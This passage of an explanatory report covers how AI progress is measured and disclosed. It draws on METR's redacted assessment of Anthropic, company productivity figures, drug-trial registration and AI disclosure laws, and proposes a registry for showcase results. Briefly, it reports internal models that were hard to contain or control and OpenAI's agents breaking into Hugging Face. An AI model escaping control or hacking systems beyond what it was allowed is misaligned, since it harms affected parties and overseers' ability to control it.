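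A model can have a high average score across requirements and still fail every task. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently with probability 0.82, it meets all ten only about 14% of the time. It would need a probability of 0.933 on each requirement to have an even chance of meeting all ten.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks also made the models look somewhat worse. Before the October results, it removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Keeping it as a twelfth task, with equal weight and full marks for Fable 5.1, would have raised that model's average only to 68%, but the headline that the models failed at everything would have been wrong. Epoch AI disclosed the removal, so readers can make this correction.

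Eleven tasks from one research institute are a small sample, and a law firm or a hospital might get different results. Still, the data are systematic and cover paid work, and they suggest that test scores had led many outsiders to overrate what the models could do without supervision.

### Stronger models inside the companies

The models in Epoch AI's study were public. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful ones, which had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release their strongest models safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe,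 and that the company might slow down or hold back.

Readers cannot check what these employees said, and employees may exaggerate a model's power out of pride or fear. But neither company, in its reported response, denied that stronger models existed, and both had already published mathematical proofs produced by unreleased models. Anyone who judged the state of AI only by public products therefore had an outdated view of it.

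METR had recently measured part of this gap at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked inside the company for eleven weeks from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal test scores, computing use and other records. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR staff use its models for free for the work.

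Using an index that combines scores on many tests, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, but called that judgement very uncertain.

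Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. With unreleased internal models included, progress looks as if it has sped up. A company that keeps its best systems private can therefore make the field's progress seem slower than it is, even if it publishes honest scores for every product it sells.

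### What Anthropic removed from the assessment

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible and would apply whether or not the details were flattering.

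Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Because METR saw the records, readers can trust its conclusion more than a company's unsupported statement, but they cannot check its reasoning.

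The assessment also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research considerably, but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

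The public statement was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the uncertainty. That uncertainty mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its research to judge whether its models are becoming dangerous. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In this case, selective disclosure led outsiders to underrate the company's progress.

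### Fast progress that is hard to measure

On 20 November, METR published a broader study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now reach 27 hours. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

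Going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.75 doublings. Over 20 months, that is one doubling every 4.2 months, a little slower than the reported rate. Growth could have sped up recently, or the difference could come from the change of tasks.

Longer tasks also make testing expensive. To time three people on each of 100 tasks that take 27 hours, an evaluator would need to pay for 8,100 hours of skilled work, or about four working years. By the time they finished, developers might have released several more models. METR therefore has to estimate the difficulty of some tasks instead of timing people on all of them, which makes the longer, more interesting horizons less certain.

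The measure works best where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises two tests of judgement in which the models did worse. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that the models struggled with such open-ended tasks, and he welcomed the attempt to measure their performance.

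A model with a 27-hour time horizon still fails half of all tasks of that length, and the figure is weak evidence of how well it handles work with no clear answer. A reader could overrate the model's judgement from its time horizon alone, and would underrate its programming after seeing only its failed test designs.

### Figures on AI-assisted research

Companies have the best records of how much AI helps their own research, so outsiders rely heavily on what they publish. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that Claude produced over 90% of its code contributions in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under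 1% in February. People supervised this work, and the estimate relied on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

A 45-fold increase in code does not mean 45 times as much research. Suppose an engineer splits the day equally between coding and other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could finish only twice as many projects, and so would write only twice as much code. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, uses this kind of model to examine what Anthropic's code output implies about the speed of its research. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions.

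Code grew far more than twofold, so those proportions cannot have stayed fixed. AI may have sped up the other half of the work too. Engineers may also be writing much more code per project, for instance by trying many more ideas but finding good ones about as often as before. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast suggests that much of the extra code adds little to progress.

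OpenAI published more useful figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), including weak results as well as strong ones. It estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

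A manager can use success rates for each type of task to decide whether to use an agent. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and writing the instructions and checking the result take half an hour. At a 46% success rate, the agent saves 0.46 × 3 − 0.5, or about 0.9 hours per task. At 79% it saves 1.9 hours, and at 25% only a quarter of an hour. Below 17% it wastes time. This assumes that the person can recognise a bad result within that half hour. GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment at Epoch AI suggests that this isn't always possible.

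OpenAI's percentages also depend on which tasks its researchers chose to give to agents. If they gave agents only work that looked suitable, the success rate on all research would be lower. If they gave agents harder tasks in October than in March, the improvement was greater than it appears. The table lists what outsiders would need to check each company's figures.

| Company's figure | What an outsider would need |
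|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code | The counting rule, and how much of the code people rewrote or deleted later |
| Code per engineer rose more than 45-fold | The number of finished projects and their value, before and after |
| Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development | A random sample of projects, with human raters who do not work for Anthropic |
| OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks | The tasks researchers did not hand over, and an independent check of the successes |

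Asking employees how much faster they work is a poor way to judge a model the public cannot use. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports and thought it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. Earlier research had also shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

Experiments can also give skewed results when participants choose which tasks to submit. In February, METR (2026) described an experiment in which developers submitted tasks and researchers decided whether they could use AI on them. One developer admitted to holding back tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, for fear of having to do them without AI. If many developers did the same, the study missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

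METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoided the problem by giving everyone the same task. It randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot tested only one task, of the clearly scored kind on which AI does best, and compared Fable 5 with an older model rather than with unaided work. But a company could repeat the method on its own research and let an outside evaluator choose the tasks.

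### Incentives after a stock market listing

Anthropic published its 90% figure in a document for investors, and by late November it had completed what Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, calls a blockbuster stock market listing. A large private investor can ask to see a company's records before investing, but most buyers of listed shares have only what the company publishes, so a memorable productivity figure is more valuable to a company once it is listed.

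A listing also makes false statements more expensive, since shareholders can sue, and this is a reason to trust that Anthropic counted its code carefully. But the share of code may not have been the most informative number available, because a company can satisfy its lawyers with an accurate figure from which readers learn little about research.

Investors may welcome evidence that Claude speeds up research, but they will be less pleased to hear that Anthropic's best model is too unsafe to sell, or that faster research has crossed a warning threshold. A listed company therefore has reason to emphasise how much code its models write and to be cautious in describing how fast those models are improving. Anthropic could give shareholders a more balanced picture by publishing how often its models fail at each type of research task, as OpenAI did.

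## Rules that require unfavourable results to be disclosed

OpenAI chose to publish how often its agents failed at research tasks, but American drug companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. Researchers have compared those reports with the trials published in medical journals to measure how much selective publication distorts the evidence. AI developers now have to disclose some of their safety findings under state and European law, but no law requires them to report failed attempts at a showcase result.

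### Antidepressant trials in the journals and at the FDA

In 2008 Erick Turner, an American psychiatrist, and his colleagues traced 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. About 94% of the published trials looked positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo, but the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, the FDA judged 38 trials positive, and all but one were published. Most of the other 36 were either unpublished or published as positive.

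*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* shows how this happened in a larger set of 105 trials. Journals published 52 of the 53 positive trials but only 25 of the 52 that the FDA considered negative or questionable. In ten of those 25, the researchers made the result look positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or swapping the primary outcome (the main measure the trial was meant to test) for a secondary one. Journal readers therefore saw 62 apparent successes in 77 trials (81%), when the true rate was about 50%.

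Selective reporting of antidepressant trials later declined. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The journal articles overstated the newer drugs' average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, half as much as for the older drugs.

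One of the newer drugs, vilazodone, was tested in seven trials. The FDA judged two of them positive, and only those two were published in a journal, so a doctor who had read every published trial would have seen only positive results.

### How registration exposes a missing result

To register a trial, a sponsor files a public record before the trial starts, stating the trial's purpose, who can take part, and the primary and secondary outcomes. Congress provided for the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 1997. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish unregistered trials, and a 2007 law required sponsors to post the results of many trials.

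Readers can then look for registered trials that have no published results. In Dye's theory of silence, a company can hide a bad result because outsiders don't know whether it has one, and registration removes much of that doubt.

Readers can also check whether the primary outcome in the paper matches the one in the registry. Suppose a trial of a useless drug measures ten unrelated outcomes, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a "significant" benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or 22%. A researcher who can pick the primary outcome after seeing the results therefore has a 22% chance of a success to report, instead of 2.5%.

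The list of trials in Turner and colleagues' second study fits this account. It gives registry numbers for 22 of the 30 trials. All 22 were published in a journal, compared with two of the eight trials without a number. Many of those eight may be older, so other changes could explain part of the difference. Registration also didn't guarantee an accurate paper. The results of two registered trials of the drug desvenlafaxine were published as significant, although the FDA had found that they were not.

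### Large heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

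The researchers had registered all 25 later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the 25, they found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If they could have switched the primary outcome to one of these, they could have reported about half the trials as successes, close to the earlier rate.

This is good evidence that registration mattered, but it may not be the whole cause. Every later trial was registered, so the effect of registration can't be separated from the effect of being newer. Ordinary heart care had also improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin found that tougher comparisons were an unlikely explanation, since about the same share of trials used a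 placebo in both periods. They say their study cannot establish the cause.

Very large trials also often fail to show a benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. To isolate the effect of registration, researchers would need to compare registered and unregistered trials of similar treatments from the same years.

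Many sponsors have failed to post results as required. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* that sponsors had posted results for 64% of the 4,209 trials whose results were due, and had met the one-year deadline for only 41%. The law allowed fines of more than $10,000 a day, but the government had not yet fined anyone. The researchers could count the missing results because the registry listed the trials.

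### What AI developers must report

California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act are the most detailed American disclosure laws for AI developers. In the EU, companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The table draws on the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and the EU texts.

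| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| What the public sees | The company's safety framework, and a summary of risk tests and results at release | Same | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
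| What only officials see | Summaries of risks from internal use, usually every three months; serious incidents within 15 days | Same summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Full safety framework and model report; incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Unreleased models | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries | Largely exempt until the company puts the model on the EU market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
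| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | EU could impose fines from August 2026 |

Both state laws deal with catastrophic risk, which they define as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They don't require a developer to report how often its model gives bad medical advice or how many mathematical problems it fails to solve.

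A developer must publish its risk tests only when it "deploys" a model, which means making it available to someone else to use. OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof but kept the model, so it would not have had to publish a report. At most, it had to send a confidential summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says that an earlier version of the bill would have made them public and that the maximum fine was cut from $10 million to $1 million. Turner could compare the journals with the FDA's reviews because the FDA had released the reviews, but outsiders can't make the same comparison for unreleased AI models while the summaries stay confidential.

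The incident rules in California's SB 53 also have a gap. A loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it kills or injures someone, though some kinds of deception by a model count without injury. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so this protection would not have covered what Tomek Korbak told METR.

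*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to check what companies report and would have to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53 as a first step because its disclosures can give legislators evidence for later rules. But they want stronger outside assessment and fuller incident reports.

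California has since passed two laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the other creates a register of auditors from 2029 (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Neither requires a developer to hire one. In September the governor asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory verification, due in mid-November. Illinois has passed its own disclosure law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The state laws' future is uncertain because President Trump ordered federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome (DWT, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

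The EU code requires the most useful evidence. A signatory's model report must include all test results relevant to systemic risk, explain how the company drew out the model's abilities, and compare the results with human scores if a comparison exists. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show only flattering examples. The company must also explain why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, reasoning that Zach Stein-Perlman could not find in the public reports of 2025. But the full report goes to the EU's AI Office, so readers outside it may never see the samples. Meta declined to sign the code.

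### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

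On 3 December the companies and the administration set deadlines for four goals of the accord. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes Semafor as calling the accord "nonbinding". The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. None of the four deadlines is for publishing the auditors' findings.

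An auditor with access to internal records could still improve on a company's own report. METR's work at Anthropic suggests asking of each audit who pays the auditor, which records the auditor can see, and whether the company can remove the auditor's findings from the public version.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is weaker on timing. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not.

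### The law on misleading claims

Companies also face general laws against misleading investors and customers. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system removed the need for people to take orders, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of them. It also found that Presto had not disclosed that another company owned the technology in the first version. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings, and the SEC did not fine it.

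Presto had made a specific false claim. It would be much harder to bring a case against a company that truthfully announced a proof and said nothing about its failures. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over silence alone under the SEC's main rule against misleading statements, but can sue if an omission makes something the company said misleading. A developer that announced one solved problem as typical of its model's work, knowing that the model had failed at hundreds of similar ones, would be at greater legal risk. American advertising law likewise requires a company to have evidence for its factual claims, but not to publish every unfavourable test.

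### Registering a showcase attempt

A clinical trial suits registration because it has a fixed plan and a main outcome, and often lasts years. AI developers may run thousands of informal tests and change the model between them. If a laboratory ran 1,000 tests a week and each took half an hour to register, the paperwork would require about 12 full-time staff and produce a record that hardly anyone would read. A workable registry would cover only attempts that a developer might later publicise as evidence of what its model can do.

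The harder problem is that developers can rehearse before they register a test. A drug company can't easily run a 500-patient trial in secret, but an AI developer can try its model on 20 problems overnight. If the model solved two, the developer could register only those two, have the model solve them again and report a perfect record.

Outsiders, such as contest organisers, can prevent this by choosing the problems after the developer has finalised its model. For problems that are already public, an auditor could compare the registry with the developer's computing records. A large effort like the one on Navier–Stokes would be hard to hide, though a short rehearsal might go unnoticed.

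The table sets out what an entry could contain.

| Filed before the attempt | Published afterwards |
|---|---|
| Model version | Any change of model during the attempt |
| The problems, how the developer chose them, and earlier tries at them | The result for each: solved, partly solved, failed or abandoned |
| Limits on tries, time and computing | The amounts used |
| Prompts, tools and permitted human help | Transcripts, or a record of each human intervention |
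| What counts as success, and who will judge it | The judge's finding and any later corrections |
| Date for publishing the outcome | A reason for any delay |

OpenAI's staff switched models and moved agents between problems during the Navier–Stokes work. A registry could allow such changes through dated amendments, as trial registries do. The final entry would have shown one Millennium problem solved and five abandoned partway. For the October release of 722 manuscripts, the company would have had to list a result for each of about 4,000 problems, and readers could have calculated separate success rates for easy and hard ones. The Advisory Group's voluntary recommendations covered only part of this information, and only called for it afterwards.

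Registration would cost little compared with an attempt that uses millions of dollars of computing. Small teams that spend less than a set limit could be exempt. The limit would have to apply to the total spent on a series of attempts, because OpenAI said each of the ten solutions it published in July cost less than $2,000.

A stronger objection is that disclosure would help rivals. A rumour was enough to start OpenAI's race for the Millennium problems, and rivals would learn even more from a public entry naming a problem. A developer could instead file a sealed entry, and the registry would publish only its hash, a short code computed from the text. Anyone could later recompute the hash to check that the developer had not altered the entry. Because there are few famous problems, a rival might guess the text and check whether its hash matched, so the entry should include a long random number.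 The registry would also have to open every entry on a set date, so that a developer could not file a hundred and open only the successful ones.

For tests of dangerous abilities, a regulator could keep the questions and transcripts confidential while the public saw the scores. In rare cases even the score might help an attacker, for example by revealing that a safeguard fails. The regulator could then let the company delay disclosure until it had fixed the safeguard.

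Disclosure rules would be harder to enforce for AI results than for drugs. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug and a journal can reject a paper, but an AI company can announce a result on its own website. Contest and leaderboard organisers could start by requiring registration for the results they recognise. Mathematicians should still accept a correct proof from an unregistered attempt.
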